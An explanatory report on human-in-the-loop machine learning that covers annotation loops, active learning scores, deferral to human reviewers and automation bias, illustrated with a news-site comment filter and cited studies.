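# Human-in-the-loop machine learning: how people are placed in the loop, who they are, and what goes wrong when one annotator works alone

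## What is a human-in-the-loop learning system?

In human-in-the-loop machine learning, people's labels, corrections or ratings repeatedly change what a model learns or does. A model here is a program that gets its behaviour from examples instead of from rules a programmer wrote. People use such systems to moderate online forums, support medical diagnosis and improve translations. Wu, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *A Survey of Human-in-the-Loop for Machine Learning*, describe the aim as training an accurate model at the lowest cost by drawing on what people already know. Human labour is expensive, so most designs limit how much they use. Andersen and Maalej (2023), in *Design Patterns for Machine Learning Based Systems with Human-in-the-Loop*, recommend that software handle the simple, repetitive cases and that a person occasionally step in for the difficult ones.

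### One turn of the loop

Suppose a news site wants to hide abusive comments under its articles, but its staff cannot read them all, so it decides to train a filter. (Such filters are common. One example is Perspective, a Google service that scores comments for toxicity and will run until December 31, 2026, according to Perspective API's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.) The site is the requester, the party that defines the labelling task and receives the data. It writes guidelines, the rules for labelling, and hires an annotator (also called a labeller or rater), a person who supplies the labels, corrections or ratings from which a model learns.

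The guidelines have to define what counts as abuse. *A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (Rahman, Imran and Damevski, 2026) does this for GitHub, a platform where programmers share and criticise code. It defines a conversation as toxic if its language could make a reasonable contributor feel unwelcome, but allows harsh criticism of the code if it stays professional. The news site could use the same distinction to remove "you are garbage" but keep "this article is garbage".

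The annotator then reads comments one at a time and gives each a label, which is the answer attached to an example. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), which had a language model do the labelling, uses the labels "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic". It defines the two toxic labels by how likely the comment is to make "you" leave the discussion. Under that definition, the label depends on the labeller's own reaction, so two people could apply it faithfully and still disagree.

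Say the annotator labels 10,000 comments. The site's engineers train the model on most of them and hold the rest back as test data, to measure how well the model labels comments it wasn't trained on. In this approach, called supervised learning, the model finds patterns in labelled examples and uses them to predict labels for new ones. If the annotator marked most comments containing "idiot" as toxic, a new comment with that word will probably get a high toxicity score. The training data includes the annotator's labels but not the guidelines, so if the annotator misread a guideline, the model learns that misreading as part of the task.

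Once the filter is live, it hides a comment that reads "you're killing me, funniest thing I've read all week", because threats in the training data contained similar words. A moderator, perhaps the same person who labelled the data, restores the comment. The engineers add it to the training data as "not toxic" and retrain the model, and the next version may handle the phrase correctly. When the model makes another mistake, someone corrects that too. This is a loop because people correct the model's output and those corrections are used to retrain it. A site that bought 10,000 labels once, trained a model and never updated it would have used human labels, as supervised learning usually does, without keeping a human in the loop.

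Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020), in *Learning from the Worst*, ran a loop of this kind for hate speech detection, with 20 trained annotators and four rounds. They began with a model trained on 468,928 entries from 11 public datasets. The annotators wrote new entries meant to fool it, saw at once whether they had succeeded, and adjusted their next attempts. After each round, the researchers set aside 80% of the new entries for training, 10% for development (choosing between versions of the model) and 10% for testing. They then trained a new model on the enlarged data, and the annotators tried to fool that one. The researchers also revised the guidelines after every round because the annotators kept needing more detail.

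In the first round, 54.7% of entries fooled the model. The share fell to 34.3% in the second round, 27.8% in the third and 27.7% in the fourth. The levelling off is hard to interpret because the annotators were getting better at fooling models while the models were getting harder to fool. Scores on a fixed test are more informative. On the fourth round's test data, the first model scored 60.9 and the fourth 76.0 on macro F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed hate and false alarms. Neither model had trained on entries from that round. The second model did no better than the first on this test, and nearly all the gain came with the third. Accuracy on HateCheck, a separate suite of 3,728 test entries, rose from 60% to 95%. That figure may overstate the improvement, because in the second round the researchers had pointed annotators towards some of the same weaknesses that HateCheck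 tests.

### What the phrase covers

"Human-in-the-loop" has a long history in arguments about autonomous weapons, and its meaning varies even within computing. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, complain that the term covers both an annotator whom a learning system repeatedly queries and a manager who could, in theory, override an algorithm's hiring recommendation. It helps to separate these quite different roles by what each person's work affects.

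The news site's annotator is one of the people who shape what a model learns. *Human-in-the-loop machine learning* (Mosqueira-Rey, Hernández-Pereira and colleagues, 2023) sorts this kind of work by who controls the learning. In active learning, the system keeps control, and the model picks the unlabelled examples that a person should label next. In machine teaching, experts in the subject are in control. Interactive machine learning involves a closer exchange between people and the system.

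Other people check a model's decisions while it is in use. Rahman's GitHub project used people mainly in this way. A small language model judged more than 124,000 conversations, a second model flagged the judgements most likely to be wrong, and people reviewed only those, roughly 1.5% of the total. The reviewers' decisions were final, but nobody retrained the language model on them. Rahman and colleagues trained only the second model on human labels, using 898 conversations that people had already annotated.

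Still others have authority over a deployed system but don't necessarily label anything, a role the European Union's AI Act calls human oversight. Under the European Commission's text of *Article 14*, the people assigned to oversee a high-risk system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output, and to halt it with a stop button or something similar. For remote biometric identification, the law also requires at least two competent people to verify a match separately before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. *Article 14* comes into force on December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, and on August 2, 2028 for the systems under Annex I.

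Baum and Laux propose a test for telling these roles apart. A person is "in" the loop if the system can't produce a decision without their contribution, and "on" the loop if the system runs by default but they can step in to change or stop it. Baum and Laux classify legal oversight as "on" the loop and say that people need real preparation to exercise it. A clerk who must click "approve" on every case but never reads any is in the loop without providing oversight. The test is useful for moderators and managers but less so for annotators, because it is defined for systems in operation, and a trained filter keeps hiding comments long after the annotators have stopped labelling.

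In *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024) distinguish the two kinds of system by who makes the decisions. If a physician chooses a treatment and software only warns that the patient is diabetic, they would call the system AI-in-the-loop, and they argue that many systems labelled "human-in-the-loop" are of this kind. The distinction affects how a system should be evaluated. Accuracy may be enough for an automatic filter, but a tool for physicians has to improve patient outcomes.

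This report covers the people who shape a model's learning and the people who check its decisions. These roles overlap. When the news site's moderator restores a comment, the moderator is checking the model's decision, and the correction becomes a label if engineers retrain the model on it. Legal authority over a deployed system is a separate issue, and a person can have a lot of it without ever changing what the model learns.

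### Ten patterns

Andersen and Maalej collected ten recurring designs and called them patterns, a term software engineers use for general solutions to common problems. Four concern training, four concern operation, and two concern cooperation between people and models at either stage.

| Stage | Pattern | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Active learning | Labels examples that the model selects |
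| Training | Visual interactive learning | Explores a visual map of the data and chooses what to label |
| Training | Trick the model | Invents or alters inputs to make the model fail |
| Training | Prompt-based learning | Writes prompts that get answers, or new training examples, from a large pre-trained model |
| Operation | Recommendation system | Makes every decision, with the model's suggestion in view |
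| Operation | Active moderation | Decides the few cases where the model is unreliable |
| Operation | Thumbs up or down | Confirms or corrects predictions while using the system |
| Operation | Continuous learning | Keeps labelling new data as the world changes |
| Cooperation | Instance-based explanation | Weighs the model's reasons or its uncertainty before responding |
| Cooperation | Crowd agreement | Labels the same examples as other people, independently; a rule then settles conflicts |

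The patterns are easy to combine, and Andersen and Maalej recommend doing so. When the news site's moderator gives a thumbs down, the retraining that follows is continuous learning. Vidgen's annotators were tricking the model, and Rahman's reviewers were doing active moderation.

Andersen and Maalej's catalogue, *Design Patterns for Machine Learning-Based Systems With Humans in the Loop* (2024), appeared in the July–August issue of *IEEE Software*. They reviewed the first 100 results from searching Google and Google Scholar for "human-in-the-loop" together with terms for supervised learning, and added knowledge from building such systems themselves. They included solutions that involve users or subject experts and excluded those meant for data scientists and engineers. They call the catalogue "likely incomplete" and leave it to later work to evaluate how useful the patterns are in practice.

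The list has no pattern for people who rate a chatbot's answers so that the ratings can train it, presumably because the search was limited to supervised learning. It also leaves out people who help decide which properties of the data a model should use. *Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning* (Wang, Guo and Chen, 2022) follows human work through the whole life of a model and describes a system in which online workers see three photographs and say what two of them have in common. The answer becomes a feature, a property that the system can use to sort the other pictures. The ten patterns therefore work fairly well as a vocabulary, but they do not cover the whole field.

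### One person and one machine

Nine of the ten patterns could, in principle, work with a single person. Several may employ more people, but only crowd agreement requires them. The standard picture of the loop also has only one person in it. *A Labeling Task Design for Supporting Algorithmic Needs* (You, Park and colleagues, 2022) describes the earlier model as having just two stakeholders, the individual worker and the machine. The field's vocabulary encourages this picture. Natarajan and colleagues note that researchers typically treat people either as sources of expert knowledge or as labelling "oracles". In computer science, an oracle is something that returns an answer on request, so a system designed around one has no obvious place for a second opinion.

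In the first round of Vidgen and colleagues' hate-speech project, a second annotator checked every entry. The second annotators objected to 1,011 of the just over 11,500 entries, and expert annotators reviewed those entries. The experts threw out 385 as entirely incorrect. For the rest, they settled the label, made small changes to the text, or both. Without the second check, all 1,011 would have gone into the data as first written.

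In a single-annotator loop, each example receives feedback from one person, whose judgement nobody else checks. A loop with many annotators can still be of this kind. If the news site hires 20 annotators and gives each of them a separate pile of comments, every comment still gets only one person's judgement. Isolation is different, and means that an annotator cannot discuss cases with peers or put questions directly to the requester. Three isolated annotators might label the same comment without communicating, while a lone annotator might talk to the site's editor throughout the day.

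Suppose a news site trains a filter to hide toxic comments, and its only annotator mistakes sarcasm for abuse. The guidelines don't mention sarcasm and the annotator has nobody to ask, so they label sarcastic comments as toxic and the filter learns to hide them. The filter still scores well because the same annotator labelled the test data. If that person later moderates the site, the sarcastic comments stay hidden, and the editors' metrics give them no reason to suspect a problem. Another annotator might have objected, or a conversation with the editor might have settled the matter on the first day, but neither would have helped if everyone involved read sarcasm the same way.

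## How does a model choose which examples a person should label?

The news site's annotator labelled 10,000 comments in whatever order they came. Many of those labels probably did little to improve the filter, since a model trained on 500 polite thank-you notes gains almost nothing from another. To avoid this waste, active learning has the model pick the comments whose labels should help most. This matters more when labels are slow to produce. Settles (2009), in *Active Learning Literature Survey*, reports that one minute of recorded speech can take ten minutes to label word by word, and nearly seven hours to label sound by sound.

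### The cycle

Most active learning begins with a pool, a large collection of unlabelled examples that somebody has already gathered. The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Draw a few comments from the pool at random and have the annotator label them. These are the start set.
2. Train the model on all the labels collected so far.
3. Use the model to score every comment still in the pool by how useful its label is likely to be.
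4. Send the comment with the best score, or a batch of them, to the annotator. Each request is called a query.
5. Add the answers to the training data and go back to step 2.
6. Stop when the labelling budget runs out or the model is accurate enough.

To judge the accuracy in step 6, the site needs test comments drawn at random, because the queried ones are an unusual selection.

The annotator has to wait while the model retrains, so retraining needs to be fast. In *A Framework for Interactive Knowledge-Aided Machine Teaching*, Taneja, Sikka and Goel (2022) built a system that sorts students' questions into 26 kinds. They ranked the questions for labeling with a very simple model that retrained in six to nine seconds, slightly less time than a person needed to label one question. A larger language model then learned from the labels and did the final sorting.

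Settles compares active learning with random selection on 2,000 messages about either baseball or hockey. After 30 labels, a model trained on the messages it was least certain about classified 81% correctly, compared with 73% for a model trained on random ones. On 400 artificial data points in two overlapping clouds, active learning reached 90% after 30 labels and random selection reached 70%. Most of the randomly chosen points lay far from the border between the clouds, so labeling them did little to help the model place the border.

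### Scoring uncertainty

The commonest way to score a comment is by how unsure the model is about it, a method called uncertainty sampling. Suppose the filter gives each comment a probability of being acceptable, abusive or spam. Write P(y | x) for the probability that comment x has label y, and call the most probable label y₁ and the second most probable y₂. There are three standard scores:

- Least confidence: 1 − P(y₁ | x). Query the comment with the highest score.
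- Margin: P(y₁ | x) − P(y₂ | x). Query the comment with the lowest score.
- Entropy: −Σ P(y | x) log₂ P(y | x), summed over all the labels. Query the comment with the highest score.

Here are the scores for three comments, with entropy in bits:

| Comment | Acceptable | Abusive | Spam | Least confidence | Margin | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
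| B | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 1.12 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 1.54 |

For comment B, the least confidence score is 1 − 0.50 = 0.50 and the margin is 0.50 − 0.48 = 0.02. Its entropy is 1.12, the sum of 0.50 for "acceptable", 0.51 for "abusive" and 0.11 for "spam".

All three scores rank comment A last, but they disagree about which to query first. Margin picks B, where "acceptable" and "abusive" are almost tied. Least confidence and entropy pick C, where no label is very probable. Least confidence looks only at the top label and ignores how the rest of the probability is spread, while entropy takes all of it into account. When there are just two labels, the three scores always agree, and each picks the comment whose probability is closest to 0.5. (A site can use the same scores on live comments to decide which ones a moderator should see.)

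### Disagreement and diversity

A second approach, query by committee, trains several models on the same labels and asks a person to label the comments on which their predictions differ most. If five models split three to two over whether a comment is abusive, the entropy of their votes is 0.97 bits. A four-to-one split gives 0.72, and a unanimous vote gives zero. Because the models share their training labels, disagreement over a comment means those labels probably don't determine whether it is abusive.

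Relying on a single model's uncertainty can leave a permanent blind spot. Dasgupta, in *Two faces of active learning*, gives an example in which the examples lie along a line and the model can only make one cut, counting everything to the right of it as positive. Applied to the news site, with "abusive" as the positive label, the comments fall into four groups from left to right:

- 45% are acceptable.
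- 5% are abusive, perhaps because they use coded slang.
- 5% are mixed, with the acceptable half on the left and the abusive half on the right.
- 45% are abusive.

A small random start set will probably come entirely from the two big groups, so the first cut falls between them, in the mixed group. The comments nearest the cut are the most uncertain, so every later query also comes from the mixed group. The model ends up with a cut that divides this group perfectly but accepts all the coded slang, an error of 5%. A cut to the left of the slang would be wrong on only 2.5%. Buying more labels doesn't help, because the model never queries a slang comment. Dasgupta's remedy resembles a very large committee. The learner keeps every cut that is still plausible given the labels so far, and queries any comment that two of those cuts disagree on. Some of the plausible cuts lie to the left of the slang,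 so the slang gets labelled.

Diversity sampling addresses the same problem more directly by choosing comments that differ from one another and from those already labelled. One method groups the pool into clusters of similar comments and selects some from each for labelling. Another repeatedly selects the comment least like any chosen so far. Used alone, these methods have people label easy comments, so designers often combine them with an uncertainty score.

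Diversity matters more when examples are labeled in batches. Suppose the site sends the annotator the 50 most uncertain comments at once, and all 50 are versions of the same joke. One label might have settled how to treat the joke, but the model scored all 50 comments before it had that label. Taneja and colleagues had a similar problem because they generated most of their questions by filling names into a few hundred templates. The pool was full of near-duplicates, and their uncertainty ranking tended to put similar questions near the top. Random order did better early on because it covered more kinds of question, but as the labels accumulated, active learning reduced the error rate by 11.2% relative to random order.

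### The cost of a wrong answer

Suppose the site ranks 1,000 comments from mildest to harshest and wants to find the cut-off from which to hide them. It first asks the annotator about comment 500. If the answer is "hide", the cut-off is at 500 or below, and nobody needs to label the 500 harsher comments. It asks about comment 250 next, and each answer halves the remaining range. Since 2 to the tenth power is 1,024, about ten labels are enough. The advantage grows with the size of the problem. In Dasgupta's version, about 20 well-chosen labels locate the cut-off as accurately as a million random ones.

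Suppose the annotator gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, at random. The chance that all ten answers are right is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. A mistake on the last question moves the cut-off by about one place, but an early mistake can be serious. If the right cut-off is comment 300 and the annotator wrongly says "keep" for comment 500, the search moves to the harsher half of the list. Even if the other nine answers are correct, the search ends at comment 501, and the filter lets through 201 comments that it should hide.

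An annotator who labelled all 1,000 comments with the same error rate would make about 100 mistakes, ten times the number of questions in the search. Yet the cut-off that best fitted those labels would almost certainly be close to 300, because the correct labels around each mistake would outweigh it. The efficient search saves money by not collecting those surrounding labels, so each wrong answer does more damage. Asking several people each question would restore some reliability but reduce the saving.

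A random 10% error rate is also a fairly optimistic assumption. Uncertainty sampling sends the annotator borderline comments, which people probably mislabel more often than easy ones. Some errors also aren't random. If one person consistently misreads a rule, the resulting errors would skew the results of either method.

Tests of active learning usually hide this problem because researchers take a dataset that already has labels, conceal them, and reveal each one when the model queries it. Taneja and colleagues did this when they compared active learning with random order. The "annotator" in such a test is an oracle that always gives the dataset's answer. Mortágua (2025), in *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning*, criticises traditional methods for assuming a single annotator who is always available, is always right and costs the same for every query. If real people make more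 mistakes on the queried comments than on random ones, a simulated comparison overstates the benefit of active learning.

The theoretical saving is also smaller when the labels are messy. Suppose the best model of a given type still disagrees with a fraction ν of the labels, and the aim is to get within a small error ε of that model. According to Dasgupta, the number of labels needed grows with ν/ε² when examples are chosen at random, and with ν²/ε² in the worst case for active learning. If ν is 10% and ε is much smaller, active learning needs about a tenth as many labels, which is a large saving but far smaller than the drop from a million to 20.

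### When people choose or write the examples

Visual interactive learning shows annotators a map in which each comment is a dot and similar comments sit close together. Andersen and Maalej recommend letting annotators who know the subject choose comments from the map, because a model selecting its own data may pick duplicates or oddities that a person would skip. A map might also fix Dasgupta's blind spot, since a cluster with no labels would be easy to notice if the map keeps it separate. But the method needs a special interface and may need trained annotators, and the map becomes cluttered when it has too many dots. Andersen and Maalej don't measure how often a person with a map does better than a good uncertainty score.

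People can also write examples that trick the model. Uncertainty sampling will almost never pick an abusive comment that the model rates as 99% likely to be acceptable, but a person who suspects such a weakness can write a comment to test it, as the annotators did in Vidgen and colleagues' hate-speech project. This is demanding because the annotator has to work out what the model has learned and where that will fail. Andersen and Maalej suggest showing annotators which parts of the input contributed most to a prediction. They also warn that retraining can have unintended side effects. The method makes most sense once a model already does well on ordinary comments, when labelling more of them would expose few new mistakes.

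People can struggle to label examples that a program generates. In an early experiment that Settles describes, Baum and Lang had a program generate images of handwritten characters for people to label, but many of the images contained no recognisable symbol. Generated examples work better when a laboratory experiment supplies the answers. Settles also describes a robot that designed and ran its own yeast experiments, at a hundredth of the cost of choosing experiments at random.

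A third option is to give a large language model the labelling guidelines themselves in a prompt, perhaps with a few labelled examples. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) compared this with labelling examples chosen by uncertainty sampling and with writing keyword rules. In the study, 37 people with no programming experience built personal filters for YouTube comments about gun control. Each participant first labelled 100 comments as a test set, then spent 15 minutes with each of the three systems, in random order.

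Writing prompts generally produced better filters in less time. The advantage came mainly from recall, the share of unwanted comments that a filter catches. Precision, the share of removed comments that were really unwanted, was similar for all three systems. But participants had trouble improving their prompts, and performance often levelled off within the first five minutes. Some tried pasting misclassified comments into the prompt as examples, which is partly a form of labelling.

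Participants sometimes found other methods easier than prompts. They preferred labelling when they could recognise an unwanted comment but couldn't say what made it unwanted, and rules when they wanted to block a particular topic or event. Prompts suited preferences that were both general and fairly clear. Labelling also took less mental effort. The prompt system used a 2023 version of GPT-4, so prompts might have a larger advantage with a newer model, but no model can follow a preference that the user hasn't managed to express.

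Taneja and colleagues tested a method in which the person labels a question, marks which words matter and which don't, and approves replacements for the important ones. The system then generates about 16 variations of each question as extra training data. This reduced the error rate by 4.2% relative to ordinary active learning, but each example took one teacher four times as long and the other eight times as long. Even accounting for the teachers' total time, the method reduced error the most. The two teachers were the paper's first two authors, who knew how the system worked and what it would be judged on, so other people may not do as well.

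### Does active learning still beat random selection?

Large pretrained models weaken the case for choosing examples carefully. A small filter has to learn what an insult looks like from its labels, but a language model has already trained on plenty of text containing insults, so labeling a few random examples may be enough to adapt it.

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found little benefit from active selection in preference training, in which a language model produces several answers to a prompt, a judge says which of two is better, and the model learns from the choice. The study used four models that are small by current standards, with up to about seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). With Qwen3-1.7B, active selection gave no statistically significant advantage over random selection, measured by how often the trained model's answers beat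 those of the model it started from. It also made each cycle of selection and training take about 20 times as long.

Active selection did help in one case where training was unstable. When the researchers trained Gemma-2B to avoid harmful answers using randomly selected pairs, its score on general ability tests fell by an average of 9.55 points under one judge and 12.35 under another. With active selection, it rose by 0.06 under the first judge and fell by 0.39 under the second. The averages for random selection reflect a collapse in some runs but not others, so active selection protected against collapse more than it saved labels. Oh and colleagues also tested only one selection rule, and another might do better. Their rule first picked the prompts with the most uncertain answers, then chose the pairs of answers that the model already separated most clearly, which is roughly the opposite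 of margin sampling.

*LLM on a Budget* (2025) reports the opposite result for a different task, in which a large language model labelled texts and smaller classifiers learned from its labels. M-RARU, an uncertainty-based method, beat random selection for every small classifier on both datasets. The size of the gain depended on how well each type of classifier estimates its own uncertainty. Models built from decision trees benefited more than transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Transformers' uncertainty estimates had to be corrected first, which took extra computation.

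Language models can also choose the examples. *Active Learning for Interatomic Potentials* (2026), a review of work in materials science, describes a system in which a language model suggests which material to test next, given the results so far. On four datasets, it found the best material after testing less than 30% of the candidates in most settings. The review compares this with testing every candidate. Testing in random order would find the best material about halfway through on average, so the saving is smaller than it looks, though still considerable.

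These results suggest that active learning helps most when a model starts with little relevant knowledge or when training is unstable. None of them shows whether it saves human work, because the labels came from AI judges in the first case, a language model in the second and recorded material properties in the third.

People who work on language software also have doubts about the savings. Respondents to the survey in *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025) expected active learning to stay relevant, but they reported that the main obstacles were complicated setup, inadequate tools and uncertainty about whether it would cut costs. A survey more than 15 years earlier had found the same three problems. A requester could check the savings on a particular task by labelling one small batch chosen at random and another chosen by active learning, then comparing the models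 trained on each using the same random test set.

### Choosing the annotator as well

If annotators differ in skill, a system can also choose who should answer each query. Mortágua describes two ways to do this. In sequential selection, the system picks the most useful comment and then the annotator most likely to label it correctly. In joint selection, it chooses the comment and annotator together, often by multiplying the comment's usefulness by the annotator's expected accuracy.

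Suppose comment D has a usefulness of 0.9, but no annotator is expected to label it with more than 60% accuracy. Comment E has a usefulness of 0.7, and one annotator is expected to label it with 90% accuracy. Sequential selection queries D because it is more useful. Joint selection multiplies usefulness by expected accuracy, which gives 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for D and 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63 for E, so it queries E. This is one way to account for the harm of wrong answers, although it may leave the hardest comments unlabeled indefinitely.

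Mortágua's own system chose annotators by their past accuracy, current mood and fatigue. With a small accuracy penalty for each level of fatigue, this produced 36.78% more correct labels than choosing by past accuracy alone, and 42.34% more with the penalty doubled. The accuracy of the models trained on those labels improved much less, by 2.49% and 3.65%.

All the annotators were simulated, which makes the larger figures hard to apply to real people. Mortágua based the effect of mood on research into workplace productivity, but found no measurements of how fatigue affects labelling and assumed the size of that penalty. The system chose annotators using the same assumed penalty that produced their mistakes, so it was almost certain to help. Some of the gain may also have come from sharing out the work. In the simulation, fatigue set in after 50 labels and increased with every 20 more, and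 a system that chose annotators only by past accuracy could keep sending queries to the same tired person.

The small improvement in the models also suggests that a model trained on many labels can tolerate a good deal of random error, unlike the ten-question search for a cut-off. The simulation didn't test what happens when an annotator consistently misunderstands the task.

A real system would also need a way to measure how its annotators feel. Mortágua suggests asking them, or using physical measurements such as pupil size and heart rate, though many annotators might reasonably refuse to be measured. Most of the methods in Mortágua's review treat annotators as separate sources of answers, and rank them and choose between them. But one method sends a query to both the strongest and the weakest annotator, so that the stronger can teach the weaker.

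## When should a person check or replace the model's answer?

Active learning directs human effort to the examples a model learns from. Once the news site's filter is running, the editors must also decide which of its answers a person should look at. There are three common arrangements:

- The model advises and a person decides. A moderator rules on every comment with the filter's verdict in view.
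- The model decides and defers uncertain cases. The filter handles most comments alone and passes the ones it is likely to get wrong to a moderator.
- The model drafts labels, and annotators confirm or correct them. The results become training data.

Andersen and Maalej recommend the advisory arrangement for difficult decisions with serious consequences, such as medical diagnoses, where an expert is responsible for the outcome. It is poorly suited to large workloads because a person still decides every case. Deferral saves much more labour, but nobody checks the model's answers in the cases it doesn't defer. With drafting, a mistake the annotator misses can also affect the next version of the model.

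### Deferring uncertain cases

Under the simplest deferral rule, the model answers when the probability of its top label is above a threshold and otherwise passes the case to a person. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes such selective review as the dominant way of combining language models with human annotators.

The threshold depends on how bad mistakes and referrals are. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (2023) traces the idea to research on abstention, in which a model may decline to answer for a constant penalty. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer and c for a referral, where c accounts for the moderator's time and any mistakes the moderator makes. If the model answers, its expected penalty is the probability that it is wrong, 1 − P(y₁ | x), so it should defer whenever that exceeds c. If one wrong answer is as bad as five referrals,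 c is 0.2, and the filter should defer any comment for which its confidence is below 80%.

Whether deferral reduces errors depends on the reviewer. Suppose a site's model is 90% accurate on 10,000 cases, so it makes 1,000 errors, 600 of them among the 2,000 cases it is least certain about. The site sends those 2,000 to a reviewer and lets the model decide the rest.

| Who decides the 2,000 uncertain cases | Errors among them | Errors among the other 8,000 | Total |
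|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| A reviewer who is 95% right on them | 100 | 400 | 500 |
| A reviewer who is 70% right on them | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| A reviewer who is 60% right on them | 800 | 400 | 1,200 |

The break-even point is 70% because that is the model's accuracy on these cases. A reviewer at that level costs money and doesn't reduce the number of errors, even if the same person would score 95% on ordinary comments. A site that tests its moderators on random comments won't learn their accuracy on the hard cases, which is the relevant figure.

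The choice of cases matters as well. If the site picked the 2,000 at random, they would contain only about 200 errors, and the better reviewer would reduce the total to 900. A person who reviewed all 10,000 and was 95% right would do five times the work and also leave 500 errors, because the model is already 95% right on the 8,000 confident cases.

Even if a person reviewed the uncertain cases perfectly, 400 errors would remain, because the model gave those answers high confidence scores. Uncertainty sampling also misses errors like these. The threshold works best when the model is well calibrated, meaning that answers it rates as 80% likely to be right are right about 80% of the time. *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention* (2026), which tested a tool for reviewing labelled images, recommends monitoring calibration as the model retrains on new labels. It also warns that people may stop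 inspecting items the system hasn't flagged.

### Learning where the person errs

A single threshold treats the reviewer as equally good at everything. Learning to defer drops that assumption by also modelling where the person tends to be wrong. The system has a classifier, which predicts the label, and a rejector, which decides whether the classifier or the person should answer. Write m for the person's answer and y for the correct one. The system makes an error if the classifier answers and is wrong, or if the rejector defers and m is wrong. The rule that minimises errors, set out in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), is to defer only when the classifier's expected error is higher than the person's:

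P(m = y | x) > P(y₁ | x)

Suppose a filter has a 65% chance of being right about a sarcastic comment, and the moderator, who often misses sarcasm, has a 55% chance. On a comment in coded slang, the filter has an 85% chance and the moderator 97%. If the moderator gets every comment on which the filter's chance of being right is below 80%, the moderator judges the sarcastic comment and the filter judges the slang, for 0.45 + 0.15 = 0.60 expected errors. Learning to defer gives the sarcastic comment to the filter and the slang to the moderator, for 0.35 + 0.03 = 0.38 expected errors.

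One way to train such a system is to add "ask the moderator" to the list of labels. During training, choosing that label counts as correct whenever the moderator's recorded answer was correct, so the model can learn which kinds of comment the moderator handles well. *Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts* (2022) points out that part of the moderator's advantage may come from information the filter lacks. The moderator might know, for instance, that two commenters are old friends who insult each other every week.

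The classifier can also specialise. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) finds a gap in performance between training the classifier and rejector together and training them in stages. When they train together, a small classifier can concentrate on the cases the person gets wrong. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) describes a setting that pushes the classifier further towards this specialisation by giving it less credit on examples the person already gets right. With that setting, training is no longer mathematically guaranteed to lead to the best rule.

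This requires examples that have both the person's answer and a correct answer from another source, and such data is scarce. In a single-annotator loop, it may not exist. If the moderator's own labels serve as the correct answers, the moderator always appears to be right, and the rule would defer almost everything to them.

### Anchoring on the model's answer

People tend to accept a plausible suggestion instead of working out their own answer, but the calculation for the 95% reviewer assumed that seeing the model's answer made no difference. Psychologists call the pull of a first answer "anchoring" and overreliance on automated answers "automation bias." If the reviewer of the 2,000 uncertain cases accepted a third of the model's 600 wrong answers and made no other mistakes, 200 errors would remain in those cases instead of 100.

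Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, measured this effect in a pre-registered experiment with 410 annotators. The main task was to label 200 quotes from conversations about vaccine decisions in New York, using 20 themes such as "not wanting to get the virus". Five people labelled each quote in every condition. One group worked unaided. The others saw themes suggested by GPT-4 as a line of text, as text that disclosed the AI source, or as labels already highlighted.

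Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggestions took longer, averaging between 66 and 79 seconds per quote compared with 54 for unaided annotators, although some of the difference may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. The suggestions also had a large effect on the labels. The themes chosen by a majority of annotators included only 40% of GPT-4's suggestions when annotators worked unaided, but between 81% and 87% when they saw the suggestions. The number of quotes labeled with one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19.

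The themes are partly a matter of interpretation, so the experiment can't measure what share of wrong suggestions people accepted. But the unaided groups could have chosen the same themes and mostly didn't. A majority vote of five offered little protection because all five annotators had seen the same suggestion. Assisted annotators felt more confident and did no worse on questions that checked whether they understood the task, so those questions would not have alerted a requester to the suggestions' influence.

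Professionals are better at resisting a model's suggestions. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2025), professional translators marked the errors in machine translations of news, sometimes from scratch and sometimes by editing marks drafted by an automatic system. Editing took 12% less time than starting from scratch for Chinese to English, but only 2% less for English to German. It also improved quality, measured by agreement with a reference in which people had revised marks made by people. On average, the translators deleted over a quarter of the drafted marks, and they added far more new marks than the drafts had contained.

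To test whether translators trusted error marks too much, Riley and colleagues added false ones to a colleague's genuine marks in one document per language pair. The translators left 12.8% of the false marks unchanged in Chinese to English and 24.8% in English to German, though one translator kept 78.8%. The false marks were placed at random on words where no human rater had found a problem. A machine's own false marks are probably more plausible and may be harder to reject.

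Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, show which wrong suggestions people miss. They asked 2,784 people to check suggested greenhouse gas figures against tables in company reports. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves but attributed them to an AI. Participants caught 82% of the wrong figures that contained a slip such as swapped digits, about 77% of those taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of those that required understanding the labelling rules to spot. Because there was no unaided group, the experiment compares ways of reviewing suggestions and can't show whether suggestions help.

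That pattern is a problem when a reviewer is meant to stop a model from learning the wrong rule. Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. This group rejected fewer suggestions, so they accepted more wrong figures but also kept more right ones, and overall accuracy hardly changed. People with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures than sceptics did. A small bonus for the most accurate tenth of participants made no clear difference.

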